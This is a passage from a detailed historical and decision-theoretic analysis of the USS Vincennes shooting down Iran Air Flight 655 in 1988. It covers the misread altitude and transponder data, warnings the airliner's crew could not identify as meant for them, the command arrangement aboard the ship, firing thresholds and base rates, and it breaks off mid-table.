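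It is much clearer that the reply did not come from Flight 655. The airliner had no Mode II equipment. The ship's system also queried it automatically every minute in Modes I, II and III, and the airliner answered only with 6760.

### "Possible COMAIR" and the hold at 20 miles

About a minute after the F-14 report, an officer saw the track slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and the air warfare adviser. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Crowe wrote that nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 identification.

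Aboard the frigate Sides, about 18 miles to the east, an operator read a Mode III code and an altitude of 7,000 feet. He judged the track to be a "Haj flight", the crews' nickname for this regular airline service. He and a colleague said they reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. An observer on Sides later described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. The frigate's captain had already judged that the contact did not threaten his ship. The timeline does not record anyone on Sides passing these judgments to Vincennes.

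By then the adviser had told Less that Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and had asked him to concur. The aircraft reached 20 miles at about 10,000 feet, still climbing, and Rogers did not fire. According to Crist, he held back because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. Instead, he ordered the crew to aim a fire control radar at it, a warning that a fighter pilot would normally notice but an airline pilot would not.

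Judging by the tapes, Rogers's crew appears not to have completed this order before he decided to fire. From 06:52 onward, the operator at the missile console pressed the button to request a radar more than 20 times. The system rejected each request because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not finished the steps needed to authorize it. The system assigned a radar to the track only after Rogers had turned the key.

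One of the signs of attack was the aircraft veering toward the frigate Montgomery, which the adviser remembered happening after Rogers ordered the radar onto it, as though its pilot had reacted. If the tapes are right, Vincennes did not yet have a beam on the aircraft. Sides had reported its own weapons on the target since 06:48, but the airliner could not detect that. The airliner's recorded course stayed between 202 and 211 degrees for the whole flight and hardly changed after the 20-mile point.

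### The last minute

At about 06:53:45 the aircraft was 15 miles away. Fogarty found that the range and altitude figures reaching Rogers over the internal circuit had been correct until then. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that the aircraft was descending. The tapes show it climbing, from 11,400 feet at 06:53:31 to 12,000 feet when it was 14 miles away and 12,370 feet at 06:54.

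At about 06:54 the airliner's pilot made a routine call to Bandar Abbas that nobody aboard Vincennes could hear. He reported that he had passed a navigation point and was climbing through 12,000 feet.

Meanwhile, the anti-air warfare coordinator was having trouble with his console, which was prompting him to select a weapon. He pressed "engage" four times and "assign" once, and each time the prompt returned. He pressed the correct button, marked for the Standard missile, three seconds after Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The missile operator asked him to confirm the order aloud. He did, and the operator authorized firing at 06:54:19. The first missile left three seconds later, and the second left one second after that.

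The last warning on the military frequency went out in these seconds, and the recording picked up a voice in the background calling for a Standard missile. Another operator was about to give another warning on the civil frequency when the missiles launched. He never sent it, but the recording of that frequency caught the noise of the launch.

The first missile hit the aircraft at 06:54:43, eight miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet. The second missile hit one second later. The radar tracked the aircraft down to 1,900 feet over the next 71 seconds.

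### The descent that did not happen

Vincennes had two separate measurements of the aircraft's altitude. The airliner's transponder sent its altitude with its replies, and the ship's radar measured it after the aircraft had climbed out of the radar's low-elevation mode. Both measurements rose steadily until the missiles hit. The last transponder reply gave 12,900 feet, and the radar gave 13,500 feet at impact. Witnesses aboard Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing.

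Many people on Vincennes remembered the aircraft descending rather than climbing, but their accounts differed. One operator said the descent began between 25 and 20 miles, while the tactical information coordinator remembered no change in altitude until 11 miles. The anti-air warfare coordinator recalled an altitude of 6,000 or 7,000 feet at the time of firing, and the tactical information coordinator recalled 10,000. A radar operator said he had heard of a drop of 5,000 or 6,000 feet, but his console had no altitude display. The combat systems coordinator never saw the aircraft descend. Crowe noted that three others supported the tactical information coordinator's belief that it was descending, but that it was unclear whether they had reached that belief independently.

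Several witnesses gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet. The tapes show that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea, and Fogarty traced the memory of the ship's air controller supervisor to that moment. Others may also have been mistaken about when they saw the figure. That mistake cannot explain the reports that reached Rogers before he fired.

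Fogarty offered a possible mechanical explanation for the reported descent, in addition to the effects of stress and expectation. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his own display. Fogarty did not establish that either happened, but the size of the error fits fairly well. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is what a listener would infer from "eleven, ten, nine" if he took miles for thousands of feet.

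The reviewers also differed on how long Rogers had been hearing reports of a descent. Crowe put the interval between the first such report and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds. Crist wrote that the air warfare adviser described a rapidly descending attacker during the final minute and forty seconds, which would mean the reports began at about the time of the decision at 20 miles. Crowe's shorter figure fits Fogarty's finding that the altitude reports were correct until 15 miles. Neither account can be checked directly because there is no recording of the internal circuit.

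The errors persisted after the engagement. That evening, the Vincennes crew reported in writing that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and transmitting Mode II 1100. In his first public account, Crowe similarly described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared his statements with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft had been climbing inside the corridor at an ordinary speed.

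The ship's equipment supplied the correct altitude throughout. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied solely on the data in his own command system, he might not have fired.

### Why the airliner did not answer

Fogarty's timeline contains five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. ICAO's experts also counted four on the civil frequency, but seven on the military one. UPI (1988) reported the experts' finding that the Airbus had no receiver for the military frequency, so its crew could not have heard any of those calls.

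The military warnings changed as the crew grew more certain. The first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", later ones an "Iranian fighter", and finally an "Iranian F-14". Even with a receiver that could pick up these warnings, the pilots of an Airbus would have had reason to think that those addressed to a fighter or an F-14 were meant for someone else.

Vincennes made three calls on the civil frequency, at 06:50, 06:51 and 06:52, addressing an "unknown aircraft" in the first and third and an "unidentified aircraft" in the second. The operator gave a course and speed each time, with a position in the first call and an altitude in the other two. In the second and third calls, the operator warned that the aircraft might be subject to defensive measures, and in the second also asked for an immediate turn to 270 degrees. The operator never mentioned Iran Air, the flight number or the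 code 6760, although the code was available on the ship's consoles. To work out that a call was for him, a pilot had to compare the figures with his own instruments during the climb. Fogarty judged the standard warnings ambiguous for this reason.

Only the call from Sides used a transponder code. According to the technical report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*, it was the only warning coded specifically for Flight 655, and it left its crew about 40 seconds to react. In Fogarty's timeline, Sides sent the call about 40 seconds before the launch, when the aircraft was 15.5 miles from Vincennes, and gave the code as 6700 instead of the airliner's 6760.

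It is less clear whether the pilots were listening to the civil distress frequency. UPI quotes the finding that they knew of a company instruction to monitor it at all times. Fogarty thought they probably were not, because they were busy with the climb and had to speak to both the local approach controllers and the control center in Tehran. The British frigate HMS Beaver, about 75 miles away, recorded the cruiser's civil warnings, so they were certainly transmitted. Controllers at Bandar Abbas and Tehran either did not hear them or did not pass them on.

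The pilots' silence does not show that they understood a warning and ignored it. Even if they were monitoring the frequency, they could have taken the first three calls as meant for another aircraft. If they were not monitoring it, nothing that Vincennes sent could have reached them.

The crew of Vincennes also could not overhear the pilot's ordinary conversations with controllers, according to the investigation described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*. American ships in the Gulf had a single radio for the civil band, which they kept on the distress frequency. Changing its preset channels could take an hour or more.

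### The captain's reasons

Rogers told investigators that 16 indicators led him to declare the aircraft hostile and fire. In the table below, "uninformative" marks an indicator that did little or nothing to distinguish an attacking fighter from this airliner. Some of these indicators were reasons to be alert or to decide soon, but were not evidence about the aircraft.

Fogarty accepted that the aircraft was on a constant bearing with decreasing range, the usual sign of a collision course. This was roughly true at first, but the bearing recorded on the tapes moved from 025 degrees at detection to 018 at 16 miles, 010 at 10 miles and 001 at impact. Ignoring the ship's own movement, the airliner's last recorded course would have taken it between three and four miles west of Vincennes. That was still close, and the difference from a collision course was hard to see in a few seconds.

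The list leaves out the evidence for an airliner: the civil-type transponder reply, the scheduled flight that was running late, and the officer's call of "possible COMAIR". The air warfare adviser's additional reasons also favored the F-14 label. One was that the signals compartment had supplied nothing to contradict it.

| What Rogers cited | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas | True | It made a fighter more likely, but airliners used the field every day |
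| Iranian fighters flew during the 18 April battle | True | A relevant precedent, though not evidence about this aircraft |
| Warnings of a threat over the 4 July weekend | True, uninformative | Such warnings came with every holiday |
| Predicted retaliation after an Iraqi victory | True, uninformative | The warnings mainly concerned small boats |
| F-14s could attack ships with Mavericks or modified Eagle missiles | Disputed | Fogarty accepted the capability and Crowe cited reports of Iranian attempts to create it, but Cox wrote that no intelligence showed Iran had fitted such missiles to its F-14s |
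| The ship's missiles were less effective inside 10 miles | True, uninformative | A reason to decide quickly |
| Nobody could identify the aircraft by eye | True, uninformative | It left the question open |
| No reply to warnings | True, uninformative | The airliner could not receive most of them, and only one was coded for it |
| Off the center of the air corridor | True, uninformative | It was 3.4 miles from the center of a corridor 20 miles wide |
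| Lower than airliners usually flew | Partly false | It was still climbing to 14,000 feet, and the last reports made it seem lower than it was |
| Increasing speed | True, uninformative | Airliners also accelerate as they climb, and it was well below the 500 to 550 knots of an F-14 making an interception |
| Constant bearing, decreasing range | Roughly true at first, uninformative | Vincennes was a mile from the center of the airliner's route |
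| No radar emissions | True, uninformative | F-14s can fly with radar off, and the ships were unlikely to detect the Airbus's narrow weather beam |
| Mode II code 1100 | False | The reply came from another source |
| Maneuvering into an attack position | False | The tapes show a nearly straight course and a normal climb |
| Decreasing altitude | False | The aircraft climbed until the missiles hit it |

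## How much time there was, and which checks fitted into it

Two of the reasons Rogers gave for firing concerned how long he could wait. He believed his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and that an F-14 might carry Maverick missiles. Those beliefs and the recorded ranges are enough to work out how much time he had.

### The deadline in miles and minutes

The airliner covered the last 18 nautical miles before the launch in about three minutes, or six miles a minute. Admiral Crowe, endorsing the U.S. Department of Defense report, put the closing speed at five to six miles a minute. The number of minutes left before the airliner reached a given limit is therefore its current range minus that limit, divided by six. The table applies this to the Maverick's 13-mile range, Rogers's own limit and the two-mile range needed for ordinary bombs.

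| Range | Approximate time (GMT) | Until 13 miles (Maverick) | Until 10 miles (Rogers's limit) | Until 2 miles (bombs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 miles | 06:51:20 | 2 min 30 s | 3 min | 4 min 20 s |
| 20 miles | 06:52:40 | 1 min 10 s | 1 min 40 s | 3 min |
| 15 miles | 06:53:30 | 20 s | 50 s | 2 min 10 s |
| Just under 12 miles, when Rogers turned the key | 06:54:05 | Already passed | 17 s | About 1 min 40 s |

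The clock times are counted back from the launch, when the aircraft was 10 miles away. Fogarty put the aircraft at 15 miles about 15 seconds later, but the other ranges on the tapes fit the earlier time better.

A captain also has to allow for the time his own missile takes to launch and reach its target. The first missile left 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key and took another 21 seconds to reach the aircraft eight miles away. At that pace, he would have had to turn the key at about 18 miles to hit an attacker before it came within Maverick range. This may explain why the ship told Less that it would fire at 20 miles. When Rogers held his fire at that distance, he accepted that an aircraft carrying Mavericks might get close enough to shoot.

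The 10-mile limit was less firm, since Rogers said only that the chance of a kill diminished inside it. Crowe justified it by "fire depth", meaning room to shoot again after a miss. The ship's system took eight seconds after the first impact to assess a kill, and another launch sequence would have taken 17 seconds, so a second salvo would have met the aircraft four to five miles from the ship. Crowe also wrote that acting near 10 miles would keep the ship outside Maverick range, which cannot be right if the missile's range was 13 miles.

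By his own limit, Rogers used nearly all the time he had. The missiles left just as the aircraft reached 10 miles.

The Maverick threat may have begun later than Rogers assumed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the missile was television-guided and the pilot had to keep the target in sight. Visibility was an estimated 8 to 10 miles, though Rogers later told Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain who interviewed him for her master's thesis, that it was 4 to 8 miles in heavy dust haze. A pilot who first saw the ship at 8 to 10 miles would have had to fly another 30 to 50 seconds after passing 13 miles. That estimate is rough, since a pilot looking down from 12,000 feet may see farther or less far than a lookout at sea level.

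### Seven minutes, four minutes or one

Accounts of the shootdown differ on how long Rogers had because they measure different intervals. The longest figure, seven minutes, covers the whole flight, and the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*, published within days of the shootdown, gave him all of it. General Crist likewise counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision. But Fogarty counted seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to impact, and Rogers turned the key 38 seconds before impact. That leaves six and a half minutes, and Rogers did not know about the aircraft for the first three.

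Fogarty estimated that about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between when Rogers first became aware of a possible threat and when he made his decision. Crist estimated about four minutes, and Crowe less than five.

Crist also wrote that the actual decision window was less than a minute, as the aircraft approached 10 miles. That window covers Rogers's final choice, after he had announced that he would fire at 20 miles and then held back.

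The time available for a check depended on who could have made it. The console operators could see the aircraft on their displays from the start, so they had more than six minutes. Rogers had less than four minutes to ask questions. Only the reports that the aircraft was descending, which came in the last half minute, left almost no time for checking.

More time would not have been enough by itself, because extra minutes help a crew only if they can use them to tell an airliner from a fighter. The crew of the Stark noticed the Iraqi jet nine minutes before it fired its first missile, according to the Los Angeles Times, but did not defend the ship. James Winnefeld, a retired rear admiral who had commanded a task force, told the paper that the real dilemma in the Gulf was less the short decision time than the ordinary commerce going on around the fighting.

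### What else the captain was watching

The F-14 report reached Rogers in the same minute the forward gun jammed, shortly before the hard turn. According to Crist, Rogers spent the next three minutes preoccupied with the boats and the jammed gun. His large display still showed the boats, and the track selected on his console was still one of them.

He had reasons for this. The boats were faster and more agile than the cruiser, and their crews were known for massed high-speed runs, raking a ship's upper works with gunfire and rockets. Fogarty called them the "wolf closest to the sled". Rogers also controlled Montgomery, and at about this time the officer in charge of surface operations told him to take control of Sides as well. Crowe added that Rogers was preparing to take command of American combat aircraft approaching from outside the Gulf.

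But the tactical action officer was directing the gun battle and ordered the hard turn, so Rogers could have given the aircraft more of his own attention. Crist acknowledged that one might criticize Rogers for not doing so and called it a matter of judgment.

### Checks that fitted

Reading the aircraft's altitude would have taken a few seconds. The console directly in front of the air warfare adviser showed it, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown it increasing. Anyone who remembered the 11,000 feet reported at 15 miles needed only one look, because the display showed more than 12,000 feet by 06:54. Someone without an earlier figure could have looked twice, ten seconds apart, and seen a rise of about 300 feet. Either check would have fitted into the 20 to 30 seconds that Crowe allowed between the first report of a descent and the decision. The adviser told investigators that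 he had no reason to doubt the people making the reports.

The officer who called "possible COMAIR" had made such a check earlier. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, identifies him as the officer keeping the record of events. Rogers had placed him behind the large screens, where he could see the adviser's readout. The timeline does not show anyone asking him to look again when the descent reports began.

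Crowe was right that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, but this was only one report, of descending altitude, and it came just before the captain fired. Crowe himself recommended that the adviser or the anti-air warfare coordinator confirm important reports, and gave descending altitude as an example.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much checking the altitude would have mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that altitude would have settled the issue, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude would have removed one of Rogers's reasons to fire but left him with enough others.

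Asking Sides would have taken longer, but a short radio question to the frigate should still have fitted, since the adviser's request to Less and the admiral's reply both fell within the minute 06:51. According to Dotterway, nobody on Sides had passed on its captain's judgment that the aircraft was no threat. Rogers, who was not aboard Sides, told her that an air tracker there was told to "Shut up" when he tried to get an officer's attention.

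The frigate's captain had based his judgment partly on how far the aircraft would pass from his own ship and partly on the F-14's weakness against surface targets, so asking for that judgment would not have told Rogers that the aircraft was an airliner. Asking for its altitude and transponder code would have been more useful. Montgomery could not have helped, because it never had the aircraft on radar.

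Meanwhile, Vincennes's own computers were sending the airliner's correct altitude to other ships over the shared data link. They gave 10,500 feet during 06:53 and 12,500 feet a minute later. Any ship receiving the link could have read the figure back to Vincennes.

Rogers told Dotterway that he had asked for the status of track 4474, the number Vincennes first gave the airliner. By the time he asked, the ships' system had changed the airliner's number to 4131, and a British warship had then sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Rogers recalled an operator answering that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. The tapes show that at 06:52 an operator selected the distant aircraft for five seconds, when it was at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

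Those figures are close enough to make the story plausible. They might also explain why the crew reported a speed of 445 knots that evening, when the airliner never exceeded about 385. They do not explain the reported altitude of 7,800 feet, and the story conflicts with Fogarty's finding that Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was at 15 miles. Fogarty also found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out confusion over 4474. Nobody recorded the internal circuit, so the question remains open.

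The crew could also have sent a better warning, rather than more of them, by adding the airliner's code, 6760, to a call on the civil distress frequency. This would have taken a few seconds. If they had sent it when the airliner was 30 miles away, the pilots would have had more than three minutes to respond, compared with about 40 seconds after the call from Sides. A coded warning would have helped only if the pilots were listening, and UPI reported that ICAO's experts could not establish whether they were.

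### Checks that did not fit, and the choice to wait

Only a fighter already on patrol nearby could have arrived in time to identify the airliner by eye. The carrier USS Forrestal, in the Gulf of Oman, launched an F-14 and a radar plane in the same minute the airliner took off, but the radar plane never detected it. The friendly aircraft then assigned track number 4474 was about 110 miles away and would have needed about 15 minutes to arrive at its recorded speed.

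Vincennes also could not reach air traffic control. Retuning its only civil-band radio to a controller's frequency could take an hour. Less's staff told ships not on a controller's frequency to try the civil distress frequency. Vincennes was already calling on that frequency, and no controller answered. Controllers in Abu Dhabi had neither radar nor radio contact with the flight.

Rogers could have waited longer, though this would have let a possible attacker come closer. Another 30 to 50 seconds would have brought the aircraft to between five and seven miles, where lookouts might have seen what it was, depending on the haze. The crew would also have had more chances to notice that it was climbing. But Rogers had already waited about 80 seconds after the 20-mile point, and his crew spent much of that time repeating warnings and trying to lock a radar onto the aircraft. More time would have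 helped only if they had used it to find out something new.

### Asking the admiral

When the aircraft was about 28 miles away, the air warfare adviser asked Less to concur in the plan to fire at 20 miles. Less agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The ship had already begun issuing warnings, and the adviser had told Less that the aircraft had ignored one.

Less had no independent view of the aircraft, so all his information about it came from the crew that was asking to fire. His flagship in Bahrain had secure voice radio and a terminal for displaying tracks, but the data link that should have fed the terminal was not working. Fogarty concluded that Less could not have verified what Vincennes told him. Less said he agreed because Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14 and reported that it was inbound, and because he had told the ship to warn it.

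His agreement was therefore no evidence that they were right. If Less would agree whenever a captain he trusted reported an approaching F-14, he would be just as likely to agree with a false report as with a true one (a likelihood ratio of one).

A superior without data can still ask questions, as Less did when he asked whether the gunboats were leaving. It was a good question because the crew could check the answer and a different answer might have changed the decision. Permission still came from the officer in charge of surface operations within two minutes of the request. Less also had firmer grounds in that case, because the boats had already fired on the helicopter.

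He could have asked something similar about the aircraft, though not every question would have helped. Learning that it was climbing at 28 miles would not have ruled out a fighter, which might also have been climbing just after takeoff. If he had asked for the transponder code, the adviser might have repeated the mistaken Mode II report. A better question would have been which code the aircraft was giving now, because the tactical information coordinator had queried it again and received only Mode III.

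Less's staff might also have asked whether an airliner was due. They had flight schedules in their operations office, but had not plotted them in the room where Less was following events. His assistant operations officer and intelligence officer were with him, and nearly three minutes passed between the request and the turning of the key. The staff did not have a gun battle to manage, and someone might have found the late flight in that time.

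The timeline shows no further report to Less before the ship fired its missiles. He had agreed to a plan to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, based on the information available when it was at 28 miles. He did not hear that an officer had suggested it was a commercial aircraft, or that Rogers had held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions.

### Command by negation and the altered watch

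Under "command by negation," Rogers's subordinates acted on their own unless he overruled them. This saved time when many things were happening at once, but he could correct only the errors he noticed. He was watching the boats, so he had little chance of noticing a mistake about the aircraft.

Firing was an exception because Rogers had to turn the key. But an operator could put the F-14 label on the large screen without his approval, and Rogers based his decision to fire on that identification. The timeline does not show anyone following up the call of "possible COMAIR".

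The ship's normal organization protected better against such errors. In Dotterway's account, the anti-air warfare coordinator ran the air team and reported to the tactical action officer, who reported to the captain. An officer responsible for the whole air picture could assess the operators' reports before they went further.

For the Gulf, Rogers gave that responsibility to the adviser beside him. Fogarty found that this left the coordinator "acting largely as a console operator". The adviser had to manage air defense for the ship and the task force, and report the air and surface situation to Less by radio. Fogarty concluded that this workload reduced the adviser's ability to assess the aircraft independently.

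The change also weakened the link between the console operators and the adviser. Fogarty, drawing on the Navy's medical experts, thought that the tactical information coordinator had seen the inexperienced new anti-air warfare coordinator as a weak leader and taken over part of his role. The tactical information coordinator reported the descent, and the adviser accepted his reports and passed them to Rogers. Rogers could also hear the internal circuit, so he could have heard the same claim from both men when the adviser was only repeating it.

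The overloaded circuit made questions harder to ask. Dotterway describes static, garbling and faint voices, and the crew had to switch between two circuits during the fight.

Crist considered the new arrangement a sound tactical decision and thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on the double check. The crew had practiced with it twice in May, but the exercise off the Philippines relied on Mode IV, so Rogers could learn little from it about how well the altered watch would catch a false report about an Iranian aircraft.

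## How certain a commander should be before firing

A second transponder query or a glance at the altitude could have changed how likely an attack seemed, but not how likely it had to be before Rogers fired. The released rules set no figure for that. Admiral Crowe wrote that commanders in combat have to go with "the weight of evidence", which suggests that anything better than an even chance is enough. But in the same review he put the burden on the aircraft to prove that it was harmless, which suggests a threshold well below an even chance.

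### The two errors

A captain in this position can err by holding fire against a real attacker until his ship is hit, as the Stark was, or by shooting down an aircraft that poses no threat.

At Pearl Harbor, American forces mistook enemy planes for friendly ones and also fired on their own. According to a 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article, they detected the Japanese planes approaching Hawaii but thought they were twelve B-17 bombers due from the mainland. When the B-17s arrived in the middle of the attack, American antiaircraft crews fired on them.

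Psychologists use signal detection theory to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. A teaching page from Hanover College applies it to the Vincennes, calling it a "miss" to mistake an attacker for an airliner and a "false alarm" to mistake an airliner for an attacker. The theory separates how well the evidence distinguishes the two kinds of aircraft from how much evidence the observer requires before calling one an attacker.

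Suppose a crew could combine everything it knew about an aircraft into one threat score. Attackers would score higher on average, but some airliners would score higher than some attackers, so any cut-off for firing would produce mistakes. As an invented example, let each group's scores follow a bell curve, with the two averages 1.5 standard deviations apart. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the crew would miss 23 percent of attackers and fire on 23 percent of airliners. If a navy that has just lost 37 sailors lowers the cut-off until its crews miss only 5 percent of attackers, they will fire on 56 percent of airliners, even though they can tell the two groups apart as well as before.

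Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error. When the two groups' averages are three standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies about 7 percent of each group. A further check can supply better evidence even when the first alarm is unreliable, but only if the check adds information. IDA, a research institute that advises the US government, notes in a review for managers of threat detection programs that a detector which often "cries wolf" can still be useful as one stage of a system that performs better than any of its parts.

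### The firing threshold

Where to put the cut-off depends on how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is attacking, W the loss from firing wrongly, and H the expected loss from holding fire against a real attacker. On average, holding fire costs p × H and firing costs (1 − p) × W. Firing is the less costly choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to p > W / (W + H).

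If firing on a harmless aircraft would be as bad as failing to stop an attacker, the threshold for firing is 50 percent certainty that the aircraft is hostile, which is Crowe's "weight of evidence" standard. If it would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent.

Shooting down Flight 655 killed 290 people (W). If a real attacker would have killed 37 people (H), as in the attack on the Stark, Rogers should have been about 89 percent sure that the aircraft was hostile before firing (290/327). If an attacker would have killed the whole crew of the Vincennes, assumed here to be 400 people, the threshold is 42 percent (290/690).

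The 42 percent threshold is hard to defend because it assumes that any attacker Rogers spared would certainly have killed everyone aboard. Two Exocets hit the Stark, a smaller ship, and most of its crew lived. If Rogers had held fire, he could still have used his missiles, though less effectively, against an F-14 closing to bombing range. One of the ship's two close-in guns was also working, according to the U.S. Department of Defense report, and the crew could have lifted the hold on firing it. H should count only the extra deaths that come from holding fire, since a captain who fires may miss and be hit anyway. A suicide attack could have killed more than the 37 who died on the Stark, but if every life counts equally, a threshold nearer 89 percent than 42 seems right.

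Besides the deaths involved, losing a cruiser would have weakened the whole force, while killing airline passengers could bring retaliation and reduce support for the United States. The first risk lowers the certainty a commander should need before firing and the second raises it, and it is hard to say which matters more.

W also depends on which innocent aircraft the captain might hit. An F-14 on a routine patrol carries two people. Weighing their lives against those of 37 sailors gives a threshold for firing of 2/39, or about 5 percent, before counting the risk of a wider war. Mistaking an airliner for an F-14 therefore makes an attack seem more likely and a wrong shot seem less deadly.

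The Stark's captain needed much less certainty before firing than Rogers did. He faced a military jet with a small crew, so shooting it down by mistake would have caused a quarrel with Iraq but would not have killed hundreds of people.

The formula compares firing now with not firing at all. While there is still time, a captain can also wait, and the only downside is the extra risk he runs in those seconds. This supports Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles, whether or not he was right to fire just outside 10.

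### Whose lives a commander may weigh more

The calculation so far gives a passenger's life and a sailor's life equal weight. Rogers's rules did not quite do so, because they made defending his ship a captain's primary responsibility. The table shows how the threshold changes if lives on one side count double.

| Deaths if the captain spares an attacker | All lives equal | Crew count double | Passengers count double |
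|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 89% | 80% | 94% |
| 400 | 42% | 27% | 59% |

There is a serious case for favoring the crew. The captain has a particular duty to the people under his command, who cannot decide for themselves whether to fire and must trust him to protect them. His ship also protects others, so its loss may lead to further deaths.

Sailors on a warship accept some danger as part of their work. The passengers on Flight 655 had not agreed to any part in the fighting, could not defend themselves and probably did not know the ship was there. It seems odd for a force sent to keep civilian traffic safe to value civilians less than its own members. A duty to protect one's own people can justify taking risks on their behalf, but it less clearly justifies moving a risk from them onto bystanders.

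If an attack would kill about 37 sailors, the disagreement over how to weigh sailors' lives against passengers' lives matters less than one might expect. A captain would have to count each sailor as nearly eight passengers to lower the threshold for firing to an even chance that the aircraft is hostile. If the whole crew is at stake, the weighting matters a great deal, because modest differences in it move the threshold from about a quarter to well over half.

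### How common fighters were

To use a threshold, a commander also needs an estimate of p. The starting point for that estimate, before anyone examines the aircraft on the radar, is the base rate, which is how common each kind of aircraft is.

Bandar Abbas had six airline departures scheduled for 3 July and about one F-14 patrol a day, so a given takeoff was 86 percent likely to be an airliner. Fogarty's list of flights shows ten departures because it has a separate line for each destination. Flight 236, for example, appears three times, always at 12:40. Counting all ten lines would raise the figure to 91 percent.

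Besides F-14s, the airfield had about six working F-4s, and between 2 and 15 June Iran flew 25 two-plane fighter patrols, nearly two a day. If those continued alongside the F-14 patrols, airliners made up about 68 percent of takeoffs, counting each pair of fighters as one takeoff.

The time of day removes most of the remaining reason to favor an airliner over an F-14. On three of the last four days, the F-14 patrol began at 07:00 GMT, 13 minutes after the takeoff that Vincennes detected. No airliner was scheduled to depart between 06:20 and 09:10. Someone who looked only at the printed schedule would have concluded that the aircraft was almost certainly not an airliner.

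That conclusion leaves out delays like the 27 minutes that Cox records for Flight 655. A late flight usually still leaves, often soon. F-14 patrols began at about 06:47 on three of the previous eight days, a rate of 0.375, and on three of the previous four, a rate of 0.75. If a late flight had an even chance of taking off in the hour around 06:47, weighing that 0.5 against the patrol rates makes an airliner 57 percent likely using the eight-day rate and 40 percent likely using the four-day rate.

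So the base-rate odds for that hour were roughly even, far from ten to one. The estimate assumes someone aboard had noticed that Flight 655 had not yet taken off. It also treats the logged patrol times as takeoff times, which may be off by some minutes. Critics who argue that the day's schedule should have settled the matter overstate its value as evidence.

### What the challenge records taught

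If an aircraft has an even chance of being a fighter, the chance that it will attack is lower, because a fighter may not attack. The best record of how Iranian aircraft behaved near American ships was the log of radio challenges, and it was easy to misread.

Of the 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A sailor judging by that experience would expect about one in 75 challenged aircraft to be an airliner. Yet more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week, or over 4,000 that month. In one July week, 1,775 passed through Oman's control center alone.

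The gap is a selection effect. Crews challenged aircraft that already looked military, so the log is a poor guide to the overall traffic. A crew that uses it as a base rate counts the same suspicion twice, first in deciding to challenge an aircraft and again in reasoning that challenged aircraft are nearly always military.

For a low aircraft coming from Bandar Abbas, takeoffs from that airfield are a fairer comparison than total traffic. Using the total would mislead in the other direction, because many of the flights in it stayed high and never approached Iran, and Fogarty considered such flights relatively easy to identify.

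The British Airways pilot who turned as directed on 8 June was presumably flying one of the two airliners in the log. Anyone who expected other airline pilots to respond as he did would have found an airliner's silence suspicious.

The log is much better evidence that, in ordinary conditions, even an Iranian military aircraft that an American crew found worth challenging was very unlikely to attack. None of the 125 challenges to military aircraft coincided with a confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping, the last of which had been in February. If one in 40 of those aircraft had been an attacker, the chance of seeing no attacks in 125 challenges would have been only about 4 percent.

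The attack on the USS Stark shows the danger of relying too heavily on a run of encounters that ended harmlessly. Summers argued in *Stark Tragedy*, a 1987 newspaper column, that the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, had no reason to expect an attack. Iraqi and Iranian warplanes had often locked their radars onto American ships, and had always veered off when warned. That experience favored holding fire, which turned out to be the wrong choice. It was still useful evidence, because unlikely attacks sometimes happen. But where a mistaken shot would kill few people, even a small chance of attack may justify firing.

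The Vincennes was in a gun battle on 3 July, so conditions that day were not ordinary either. In the one recent precedent, on 18 April, one of eleven F-4s kept closing on an American cruiser.

Older practice also set a very low threshold for firing. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, for years an aircraft had to prove itself friendly, and one that failed would almost certainly draw fire. That threshold makes some sense where most unidentified aircraft are enemies and friendly pilots know the signals, but even there it can be disastrous. Off Sicily in July 1943, after a day of German raids, American gunners fired on 144 of their own transports carrying 2,000 paratroopers and destroyed 23 of the planes, even though they were flying an agreed route and showing the agreed lights.

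### Adding the evidence, and one false reading

Of 100 takeoffs like the one at 06:47, about 50 would be airliners and 50 would be fighters, based on the estimate for that hour. Suppose 15 of the fighters were coming to attack and 35 were on patrol. This 30 percent attack share is a guess in Rogers's favor, more than three times the one in eleven recorded on 18 April and far above anything in the challenge log.

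The next table gives the chance that each kind of aircraft would produce each piece of evidence. **All the figures are illustrative**, and nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Airliner | Fighter on patrol | Attacking fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer to warnings | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Course toward the ship | 90% | 30% | 90% |
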